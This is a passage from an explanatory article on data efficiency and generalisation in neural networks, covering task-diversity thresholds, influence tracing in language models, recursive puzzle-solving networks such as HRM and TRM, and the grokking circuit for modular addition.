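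The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined the Pythia models, which differ in size but share the same training text. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several. Either most tokens depend on many quanta or the learning isn't discrete, and they say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. They also grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions by the weights involved, as a rough way of finding its quanta. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The method has an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps.

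If the quantisation model is roughly right, it explains why a general model needs so much text. Suppose a step in algebra is useful in one example out of a million and takes 1,000 examples to learn. A model would need a billion examples of ordinary text to learn it, but only 1,000 from a textbook that drilled the step. A small, well-chosen training set could therefore teach any skill that its designer knew to include. But if Sutton is right about complexity, reasoning about arbitrary problems may draw on thousands of rare skills that nobody has listed but that a large corpus contains.

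### A threshold in the number of tasks

The quantisation model predicts when a network will learn a skill, but it doesn't explain why the network would learn a rule instead of storing examples. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found that whether a network learns a rule can depend on how many different tasks it has trained on.

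One experiment studied in-context learning, in which a network picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. In a simplified version of the task, the prompt pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, and the network must predict the number that goes with 4. The hidden rule is "multiply by 3", so the answer is 12. In the real experiment, each input had eight numbers, each with its own hidden multiplier, the answers contained random noise, and a prompt held up to 16 examples.

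Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed pool of tasks, each with its own eight multipliers, and trained transformers on fresh examples of those tasks. They then compared the predictions with those of two ideal methods:

- The lookup method knows only the tasks in the pool and weighs each one by how well it fits the prompt. If the pool held only "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5", this method would settle on 2 in the example above and answer 8.
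- Ridge regression estimates the multipliers from the prompt. It assumes only that they come from a bell curve centred on zero, so it also works for tasks outside the pool.

With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the transformer performed like the lookup method, doing well on the pool's tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it came closer to ridge regression. When the pool had 16,384 tasks or fewer, training on more examples of the same tasks moved the transformer towards lookup and away from ridge regression, but when the pool had 32,768 or more, it moved the transformer closer to ridge regression, even on tasks it had never seen.

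The lookup method has a lower training loss than ridge regression, because it uses the exact list of tasks in the pool. So the network generalised even though the lookup method would have reduced the training loss further.

Adding more data therefore did harm when it covered too few tasks. Raventós and colleagues conclude that both the size and the diversity of the data have to increase. In the same experiment, a few examples of a new task were enough only after training on many other tasks. A transformer trained on 32,768 tasks could work out a new one from at most 15 examples in its prompt, but one trained on 64 tasks could not, however many examples of those 64 it had seen.

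In a smaller network trained on too few tasks, the predictions first moved towards ridge regression and later away from it, towards lookup, which is the reverse of the order in grokking. More training therefore does not guarantee a general rule, because with too little variety it can undo one that has begun to form.

The threshold is hard to apply to language. Raventós and colleagues could count their tasks because they had made them, but they note that nobody has a clear way to divide a text corpus into tasks. Their result makes a threshold plausible for language models but doesn't show where it would be.

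### Tracing answers back to documents

A language model's training text can show whether the model depends on stored answers or on something more general. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated which pretraining documents influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights.

The direct method would be to remove a document, train the model again and see how its answer changed. Nobody can do this for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues used an approximation:

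influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, ∇L(x, θ) is how the loss on the document changes with the weights, and ∇f(θ) is the same for the loss on the model's answer. H is the curvature of the training loss, which is needed to estimate how far the weights would move. To check the method, Ruis and colleagues took a fine-tuning set, removed the documents the method ranked as most influential, and retrained a model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

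They applied the method to 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens. For each model they used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the world's tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, and simple equations.

If a model answers by retrieval, the documents that contain the answer should rank high in influence. For factual questions, Ruis and colleagues found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, they found it twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one, even when they counted answers whose steps were spread over several documents. A search of part of the sample found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500 for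 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample.

Documents that explain a method ranked higher. Documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematics, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Influence scores correlated in this way in three of the four combinations of model and task, but not for most factual questions. The correlation mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

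The models also depended less on any single document when they reasoned than when they recalled facts, and the difference was larger in the 35-billion-weight model. This fits the idea that a general procedure forms from small contributions from many documents. Code was especially influential, and documents from the question-and-answer network StackExchange appeared near the top of the rankings about ten times as often as their share of the training data would predict.

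Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that they sampled only a small part of the pretraining data and might have missed rare documents that mattered most. They consider this unlikely because the high-ranking documents were clearly relevant, and because a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. Their evidence is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Influence carried over between questions of the same kind but generally not between different kinds, such as slopes and arithmetic. That points to a procedure for each kind of problem rather than one general reasoning circuit, though their method doesn't involve looking inside the model for either.

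If procedures matter more than individual answers, pretraining doesn't have to include every possible problem. Ruis and colleagues suggest that developers could focus on high-quality demonstrations of many different procedures. This still emphasises variety but weakens the case for volume.

### Reasoning data early or late

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on worked solutions only during fine-tuning can catch up with one also trained on them during pretraining. They trained four 8-billion-weight models from scratch at NVIDIA, each on one trillion tokens. One was pretrained only on general text, code and mathematics. For each of the other three, question-and-answer reasoning data made up 20% of the pretraining data.

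One of these three models received 336 billion varied tokens of uneven quality, another received 1.2 million careful solutions from the OpenThoughts project, and the third received both sets. Akter and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on the careful solutions.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 29.9% |
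| Careful solutions | 55.0% | 37.3% |
| Large varied set | 64.1% | 46.7% |
| Both sets | 64.1% | 51.0% |

The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so the lower scores in the last column don't mean that fine-tuning made the models worse. The important result is that fine-tuning did not close the gap between the first model and the others. After further training with reinforcement learning, the model pretrained on both sets scored 45.2% on AIME 2024, against 12.3% for the one pretrained without reasoning data. On GPQA, the lead was only 3.5 points.

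Variety made the larger difference in pretraining, where the varied set added 11.4 points and the careful solutions alone added 2.3. Repetition may explain part of the gap. The reasoning share of pretraining was about 200 billion tokens, and the 1.2 million careful solutions would have to average nearly 170,000 tokens each to fill it without repeats, so the model must have seen the same ones many times.

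In fine-tuning, quality mattered more. The three models with reasoning data in pretraining averaged 45.0% after fine-tuning on the careful solutions and 31.5% after fine-tuning on the large varied set. Doubling the varied data at this stage barely changed the average and lowered mathematics scores by 4.9 points. This agrees with the LIMO results and is consistent with the broader view that pretraining needs varied data, while fine-tuning can use a small, carefully selected set.

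Akter and colleagues tested whether the first model could catch up if it was given twice as much fine-tuning data. Its average rose to 34.0%, still below the 37.3% of the weakest model with reasoning data in pretraining. They report a gain of 7.4 points, but their starting figure of 26.6% appears to be an average over several fine-tuning sets. The gain is about four points when measured from the 29.9% in the table above. In science, the extra data did close the gap, as the first model scored 40.7% and the weakest model with reasoning data in pretraining scored 40.0%.

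They conclude that fine-tuning cannot replace reasoning data in pretraining. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that doubling the amount of fine-tuning was not enough. The other models received reasoning data in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so they may have done better because they saw more of it in total, not because they saw it earlier. The learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, was also 60 times lower in fine-tuning than at its peak in pretraining. A fair test of timing would give every model the same total amount of reasoning data and vary only when it appears.

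Developers can also add this data between the two stages. In mid-training, a model continues to predict text, but the text is narrower in range and closer to the problems it will meet later. Zhang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning alone with mid-training plus reinforcement learning, using the same total computation for each. The combination did 10.8% better on the hardest artificial problems. A model can therefore get some of its preparation after its main pretraining, though in this case it was still trained to predict text, and the training took considerable computation.

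Little is known about how frontier developers divide their effort between these stages. Akter and colleagues note that most developers don't disclose what is in their pretraining data and are even less open about their use of reasoning data in mid-training. The LIMO paper's figure for the mathematics in Llama 3's training suggests that reasoning data was already a large part of pretraining by 2024, but one model isn't enough to establish how developers train today.

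### Coverage or rules

The main objection to this line of argument is that more data may improve a model's coverage without teaching it rules. As a corpus grows, a new question becomes more likely to resemble one the model has already seen. Ruis and colleagues observe that studies favourable to language models' reasoning and studies that find it brittle both report that performance depends on how often similar problems appear in the training data.

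A lookup table benefits from more data too. If the test questions came from the whole modulo-7 table, a network that had stored 35 of the 49 cells and guessed the rest would get about 37 right, or 76%. Each additional cell would raise its score without the network having to learn addition. Scaling laws can't rule out this kind of improvement, because they measure loss on text of the same kind as the training data. Michaud and colleagues mention an earlier model by Marcus Hutter in which a system learns a feature as soon as it has seen it once. Even that simple form of storage produces a power law if the features' frequencies follow one. The quanta in Michaud and colleagues' own model can be facts as well as algorithms, so a smooth scaling curve is equally compatible with a model that mostly stores facts.

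The regression experiments are the best reply, because the difference between coverage and a rule can be measured there. Raventós and colleagues considered whether their network was only blurring the tasks it had stored, so that each one also covered similar tasks. They built a lookup method that did this, tuned the amount of blurring to work as well as possible on new tasks, and found that the transformer still did better.

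They also increased the number of multipliers in each task. The number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of multipliers, so a network that relied on covering the space of tasks should have needed exponentially more training tasks. With 8, 16 and 32 multipliers, the threshold was only about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks. It roughly doubled each time the number of multipliers doubled, which makes sense if the network had learned a method for finding the multipliers.

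Broad coverage may even help a model learn rules. If Varma and colleagues are right about circuit efficiency, training on many different sums favours learning addition over memorising each answer. The argument is strongest for problems with a compact rule and too many cases to store, and it hardly applies to questions that are mostly matters of fact.

The reply is less complete for language models. Ruis and colleagues show that a model can draw on shared procedures for simple mathematics, but they accept that it may retrieve answers in other cases, especially when a problem appears often in its training data. They chose tasks that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, so their results don't show what happens on unfamiliar problems that the training data doesn't cover.

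These experiments also do not establish that large data is necessary. In the regression networks, stronger weight decay consistently lowered the number of tasks required, though it also made the predictions worse. In the smaller network, adding or widening layers raised the number required. The amount of variety a network needs therefore depends partly on its design and training.

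## The case for designing and training networks for compact reasoning

If a network's need for data depends partly on its design and training, researchers can try to reduce that need directly. Some look for designs and training methods that produce general procedures, instead of waiting for these to appear as a by-product of more text.

### How much less data people need

The main motive for this approach is that people learn from far less data than models do. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He argued that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make some of the mistakes models make.

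Sutskever gave no figures, but by a rough calculation, a child who took in 150 words a minute for ten hours a day would reach about 490 million words by age 15. Patel said in another interview that Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens. A token is usually a little shorter than a word, so this is more than 20,000 times the child's total. The calculation leaves out everything a child learns by seeing, touching and moving.

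One reply is that evolution had already done much of the training. Sutskever largely accepts this for vision and movement. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but he thinks his own eyesight was already good enough for driving when he was five. He doesn't accept it for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for. He infers that people have a better way of learning. He said he had opinions about what that way was but would not discuss them. He also allowed that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make human learning harder to copy.

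The inference from mathematics isn't conclusive, because people may learn it with circuits that evolved for other purposes, just as a model with a circuit for counting through the days of the week could reuse it for sums modulo 7. But evolution can't have supplied as much finished knowledge as pretraining does. Patel points out that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, too little to record the strength of every connection in a brain, so it must pass on something closer to a method of learning. The human case shows that a learner can manage with less data, but not how to build one.

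Sutskever wants a system that resembles an eager 15-year-old and learns each job by doing it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that current models can't do this because developers freeze the weights before release. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in the same article, thinks continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a new method.

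### Karpathy's cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, talked to Patel in October 2025 about what such a learner might contain. He said pretraining does two unrelated things. The model picks up facts, and it forms the circuits that let it solve problems and learn from its prompt. He thinks the facts are probably a hindrance, because models rely on them too much and do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet. He would remove most of the memorised material and keep a "cognitive core", which would hold the algorithms for thinking and look up facts when needed.

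This is close to the distinction between memorising and generalising circuits. Karpathy notes that a language model can recite a random string after training on it once or twice, which no person can do. He considers this human weakness an advantage, because people who can't store everything have to look for patterns. Weight decay puts similar pressure on a network by penalising the weights it uses for storage.

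Karpathy guessed that a good core might need a billion weights, compared with about a trillion in the leading models of the time. He said most internet documents are so poor that large models use most of their capacity compressing them. Patel thought the core could be much smaller. Karpathy's earlier definition, in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, allowed a few billion weights. None of these estimates of the core's size comes from an experiment.

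His plan also depends more on large data than the idea of a small core suggests. He would use capable models to filter the pretraining text, and he expects developers to distil the core from a much larger model by training it on that model's outputs. As with the LIMO examples, the last stage would need little data because an earlier model had been trained on a great deal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the premise, doubting that knowledge hinders reasoning at all. It's hard to test who is right because models learn facts and form reasoning circuits together during pretraining.

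### Using the same layers many times

Some researchers have tried to train small reasoning networks from scratch, without any text. These networks apply the same few layers repeatedly. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a fixed number of steps before it answers, unless it writes out a chain of thought. Repeating layers adds steps without adding weights, and may also help networks that store two facts but fail to combine them.

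Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, built a network of this kind with 27 million weights. (They are a different group from the one that trained on the sail problem.) The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, has a fast module and a slow module, each a transformer with four layers. Each module keeps a state, a set of numbers that it updates:

fast state ← F(fast state, slow state, question)

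slow state ← S(slow state, fast state)

For a Sudoku, the question is the grid with its clues. The fast module updates its state twice, then the slow module updates its state once. The modules repeat this sequence once more, and an output layer converts the slow module's state into a completed grid.

The network can repeat this pass up to 16 times, each time starting from the states produced by the previous pass. During training, the researchers compare the grid with the correct solution after every pass and adjust the weights, a method called deep supervision. The network also learns to predict when to stop. Jolicoeur-Martineau calculates in *Less is More* (2025) that with 16 passes it is equivalent to a network of 384 layers.

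Wang, Li and colleagues took the two speeds from neuroscience. Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, thought the biology unnecessary and built a simpler version, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It has one network with two layers and at most 7 million weights on most of the puzzles. It keeps three things: the question x, its current answer y, and working notes z, which are numbers that nobody can read directly. It solves a Sudoku as follows:

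1. It starts with the clues as x and a standard starting value for y and z.
2. It updates the notes six times, each time using x, y and z.
3. It updates the answer once, using y and z.
4. It does steps 2 and 3 three times in all, which completes one pass.
5. It makes up to 16 passes, keeping the answer and notes from each for the next.

The notes play a role similar to a chain of thought, but the network never has to put them into words.

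TRM's main technical change is how far back training traces an error. HRM traces it through only the last two of its six updates, which saves memory. That shortcut is valid if the states have already settled, but Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that they haven't after so few updates. TRM traces the error through all seven updates in the last round of a pass, which raised its accuracy on difficult Sudokus from 56.5% to 87.4%.

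### Scores from a thousand puzzles

Both groups trained their networks from random weights, separately on each of three kinds of puzzle, with about 1,000 examples or tasks for each kind. Sudoku-Extreme puzzles require a good solving program to backtrack 22 times on average. In Maze-Hard, the task is to find the shortest route through a 30-by-30 maze. Each ARC-AGI task includes two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of ARC-AGI-1, and both allow two attempts.

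Jolicoeur-Martineau gives these scores, in which the ordinary transformer had the same training data as the others:

| Network | Weights | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 27 million | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
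| TRM without attention | 5 or 19 million | 87.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

The Sudoku results are good evidence that design can reduce the need for data. Wang, Li and colleagues tested on 423,000 puzzles, none of which was a rearrangement of a training puzzle, so a lookup table would have solved none of them. An ordinary transformer of the same size solved only 16.9%, even when they trained it on the full collection of 3.8 million puzzles.

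The HRM paper's abstract makes the model sound as if it needed less data than it did. It mentions 1,000 training examples and "nearly perfect performance" on Sudoku, but HRM achieved that performance only when trained on the full collection of puzzles. With 1,000 puzzles, it solved 55%. Even TRM failed on one puzzle in eight, whereas a network that had learned a complete method for Sudoku would solve them all. Wang, Li and colleagues thought the changes in HRM's provisional answers resembled a search with backtracking, but they did not identify the algorithm.

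Bigger networks did worse on these small training sets. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled TRM's layers and halved the repetitions to compensate, its Sudoku score fell to 79.5%. She suspects repetition helps because a tiny network overfits less, but has no theory to support this.

TRM's training shares several ingredients with grokking experiments: strong weight decay, 60,000 passes through a small dataset, and a loss function from a paper on grokking. But we can't tell from its final scores whether it generalised late, as a network that grokked would. Jolicoeur-Martineau describes the reverse pattern in HRM, which tends to overfit quickly on small datasets and then become unstable. To prevent this in TRM, she used a running average of the weights, without which its Sudoku score was 79.9%.

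### Which parts of the design mattered

ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, tested HRM in August 2025 and published the results as *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On non-public tasks, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize considered the 32% impressive for such a small model. That score was nine points lower than HRM's score on public tasks, but a model that had merely overfitted to the public tasks might have dropped to 10% or less.

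HRM's two-speed design contributed little. When ARC Prize replaced it with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the procedure, the score came within about five points of HRM's, and HRM used more computation. Most of the benefit came from repeating the whole pass. Going from one pass to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score.

Repeated passes mattered most during training. ARC Prize trained one network with up to 16 passes, then allowed it only one at test time. It scored over 15 points more than a network trained with a single pass. Training it to refine its answers had evidently changed what the weights learned, so extra passes at test time weren't the only source of the gain.

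Repetition inside a pass may still be useful despite these results. Jolicoeur-Martineau published TRM after the audit and accepted its finding about HRM, but argued that better training could make the inner repetitions contribute more. With fewer of them, TRM's Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 73.7%. TRM improved on HRM by only 4.3 points on ARC-AGI-1, so the evidence for her view comes mainly from Sudoku.

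### What counts as an example

The figure of 1,000 puzzles excludes augmentation, in which researchers alter training examples to make new ones. For example, swapping the 3s and 7s in a Sudoku changes how the puzzle looks, but the rules still hold. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 such variants of each puzzle, or about a million training examples. For ARC-AGI-1, rotating, reflecting, shifting and recolouring turned 960 tasks into nearly a million versions.

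A million variants contain less information than a million independent puzzles, but they give the network the researchers' prior knowledge of which changes don't affect the rule. The corresponding step in the modulo-7 table would be to add the mirror image of every visible cell, which would fill most of the holes without any learning.

ARC Prize found that HRM did almost as well with 300 variants as with 1,000, and with 30 it came within 4% of its best performance. Variants are also used at test time, when the network solves many versions of a task, reverses the changes and takes a vote. ARC Prize found that this mattered less than using variants in training. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined the same voting procedure in TRM, because the original results had not separated its contribution from that of the design.

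The maze result is harder to dismiss because Wang, Li and colleagues used no augmentation for mazes. After training on 1,000 mazes, HRM solved 74.5% of the unseen ones. But each maze provides many labels, since the network learns whether each of a maze's 900 cells lies on the shortest route. The 1,000 mazes therefore provide 900,000 labelled cells, while each cell of a modular addition table provides one answer.

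ARC-AGI raises a different problem, because HRM trains on the example pairs from the tasks it will be tested on. The answers to the test grids stay hidden, so this isn't cheating. But when ARC Prize trained HRM on only the 400 test tasks, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% when trained on all 960 tasks. Most of its ability therefore came from the two or three example pairs in each test task and their variants, and relatively little from other tasks.

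ARC Prize describes this both as memorising solutions to specific tasks and as writing a small program for each task into the weights. The second description is better, because the network has to apply each task's rule to a grid it hasn't seen, which a lookup table like the one for the modular sums couldn't do. These programs are generalising circuits with a very narrow range. CompressARC goes further and trains on one puzzle at a time, with no other data. According to ARC Prize, it solves about 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1.

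### Gwern's proposal for very large networks

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern (2024) takes the opposite approach to size and suggests training networks with trillions of weights on small, varied and heavily filtered datasets. Training would use relatively few steps and very high learning rates that rise and fall in cycles. He expects such a network to memorise little and perform badly until near the end of training, then reach a solution that generalises as people do. He calls this jump "catapulting" and links it to grokking.

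The case is partly inspired by the brain, which, as Transformer notes, has far more connections than any leading model has weights, yet learns from less data. Gwern suggests that this is because language models keep variance low while brains keep bias low. Bias is the error that remains when averaged over all the training sets a learner might have seen, and variance is the error that depends on the particular examples it saw. He suggests that combining enormous size with harsh training would move a network towards the brain's low bias.

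Gwern rates his own speculative proposal "unlikely" to be right, and suggests trying it first on arithmetic and on classifying small images. The existing evidence on size is mostly unfavourable. More layers made TRM worse, and in the smaller regression network of Raventós and colleagues, adding or widening layers raised the number of tasks required. Neither experiment used sizes or learning rates close to those Gwern has in mind, so they don't rule out his idea. But they provide no evidence that a larger network will need less data under ordinary training.

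### One family of puzzles at a time

TRM beat several much larger models on ARC-AGI, but not the best of them. When Jolicoeur-Martineau published it in October 2025, it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.9%. A version of xAI's Grok 4 had already reached 16.0%, and a custom system built on Grok 4 had reached 29.4%. On ARC-AGI-1, that system scored 79.6%, against 44.6% for TRM. The large models also solve these tasks from examples in the prompt, without separate training on each task.

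This comparison weakens the claim that large language models can't do this kind of reasoning. It is weaker evidence about data efficiency, because Grok 4 and TRM differ enormously in training data and in size (1.7 trillion and 7 million weights, respectively). It also isn't evidence against repetition, since a model that writes a long chain of thought also uses the same layers many times.

A more serious objection is that each small network handles only one family of puzzles. The best design also varies between families. TRM without attention was the best at Sudoku but solved none of the mazes. None of these networks can read a question in English or answer one about the world. Karpathy accepts that a useful core would need some basic knowledge, because a model that had to look up everything couldn't think. The core would also have to understand what it looked up, and these puzzle experiments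 don't show how to learn language from a small amount of text.

Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly used the same puzzles. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) changes the type of layer inside TRM, and *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) develops a probabilistic version. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) studies many more iterations, but still turns 1,000 Sudokus into about a million training examples. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines the mechanisms HRM uses to solve Sudokus and mazes. For ARC-AGI, it omits the experiments that alter the network's internal activity, because the tasks differ too much for the results to be interpretable.

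HRM can't attempt a new ARC task without further training, because it has to learn during training what each task's label means. Its input is one grid and the label that identifies the task, never the task's example pairs together. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they had also tried including the examples in the input. This worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but labels worked much better on the small official set. ARC Prize did not check the claim. If it's correct, it fits the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found: a small network can learn one puzzle from a few examples, but it must train on many different puzzles to learn how to work out new ones.

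## The grokking experiments and the circuit they uncovered

The developers of HRM trained a small network to solve Sudokus but could not identify the procedure it had learned. Researchers have come much closer to doing so for networks trained on modular arithmetic, because there are few enough possible questions to test a network on all of them and the networks are small enough to analyse in detail.

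### Division modulo 97

Power and colleagues trained transformers on tables of binary operations, which combine two inputs into one output. They wrote each cell as an equation of five tokens: the first input, the operation, the second input, an equals sign and the answer. The transformers only had to predict the answer. Each had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that represent the tokens.

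Their best-known run used division modulo 97. As a smaller example, 3 divided by 5 modulo 7 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Division by 0 has no answer, so the modulo-97 table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 cells. The network trained on a random half of them.

Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The test loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, so the network's predictions for the hidden cells got worse before they got better. Someone who stopped training at 50,000 steps could have concluded that the network was unable to learn division.

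Power and colleagues ran this experiment without weight decay and allowed ten times their usual number of steps, to show how late generalisation can begin. Such long delays were typical of training sets barely large enough for the network to generalise within the steps allowed. With larger sets, training and test accuracy rose closer together.

### Which tables the network could complete

Symmetrical operations such as addition tended to need a smaller share of the table than asymmetrical ones. Subtraction and division, which are both asymmetrical, needed about the same share as each other, although most people find division harder.

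The reason is that the network sees only arbitrary symbols. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ | 3⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value modulo 7** | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Modulo 7, each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. This is correct, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Multiplying these six numbers is therefore the same as adding modulo 6 with the symbols renamed, and dividing them is the same as subtracting, so a network that receives only symbols can't tell the operations in each pair apart.

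The network also learned to complete a table that combined two rules, in which the answer was x divided by y when y was odd and x minus y when y was even.

The network memorised its training examples for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 but did not generalise, even when Power and colleagues trained it on 95% of the table. This formula is short, so a rule that is compact on paper may still be one that a network cannot learn. The network might have generalised with more training, though, because these runs stopped at 100,000 steps, when the division run above had barely begun to generalise.

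Power and colleagues also looked for signs of what the successful networks had learned. They made two-dimensional plots of the output weights from networks trained on modular addition, and connected each number to the one 8 higher. In some networks, the connected numbers formed a loop. This structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay. The plots don't show that the networks use the loop to add.

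### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues worked out how a network can add with such loops. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the modulo-113 addition table, about 3,830 pairs. It soon fitted the training data, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the data.

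The procedure they found resembles reading a clock. Suppose the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, 51.4° apart, with 0 at 0°. Then 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. The two angles add up to 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the position of 1. This is the right answer to 3 + 5 modulo 7, because dropping the full turn is the same as subtracting 7.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on the circle. It then works as follows:

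1. It converts the inputs a and b into cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b), where w_k = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency. It sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are, and at frequency 2 they are twice as far apart as at frequency 1.
2. The attention mechanism and the neurons after it combine these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using two identities taught at school. If the input angles are x = w_k a and y = w_k b, then cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and sin(x+y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
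3. The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of each possible answer c, which gives the score cos(w_k(a+b−c)). The score is 1 when c is right and lower otherwise.
4. The network repeats this at several frequencies and adds the scores to get the logit for c.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the first identity gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.62, which is the cosine of 51.4°. The table shows the scores for all seven possible answers.

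| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| **Total** | **−0.5** | **3** | **−0.5** | **−0.5** | **−0.5** | **−0.5** | **−0.5** |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the next-best answer scores 0.62. With all three frequencies added together, the right answer scores 3 and every other answer scores −0.5, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at the others.

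The extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is larger. With 113 numbers on one circle, the nearest rival scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, so the network would need very large weights to answer with confidence. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five main frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, that wrong answer totals about 1.4, against 5 for the right one.

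### Removing parts of the network

Nanda and colleagues used ablation to test whether the regular patterns in the weights contribute to the network's answers or are just a by-product of training. They changed or removed parts of the trained network and measured the loss again.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of the five cosine scores | 0.00000005 |
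| Remove everything except the five main frequencies from the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the cosine and sine signals at those frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten signals and keep the rest | 5.27 |

The last result is worse than guessing at random among 113 answers, which gives a loss of 4.73. The network therefore depends on these ten signals, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Removing any one frequency also made the loss much worse. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything else, the loss fell, so the rest was slightly harmful.

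The researchers trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each used a different set of three or four main frequencies. Removing those frequencies again made the networks perform worse than random guessing, while removing everything else improved their performance. So the networks all learned the same kind of procedure, though the details differed.

### What happens before the jump

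Once Nanda and colleagues knew the main frequencies, they could measure how much of the circuit already existed at earlier stages of training. They used two such measurements, which they call progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the main frequencies are kept in the logits, so it shows how well the circuit works on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed, so it shows how well the network performs without the circuit.

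The measures divide the run into three phases:

1. In memorisation, up to epoch 1,400, the training loss and the excluded loss both fall. The network is learning the training answers without the main frequencies.
2. In circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall. The network increasingly uses the circuit for answers it had memorised, yet the ordinary training and test losses barely change.
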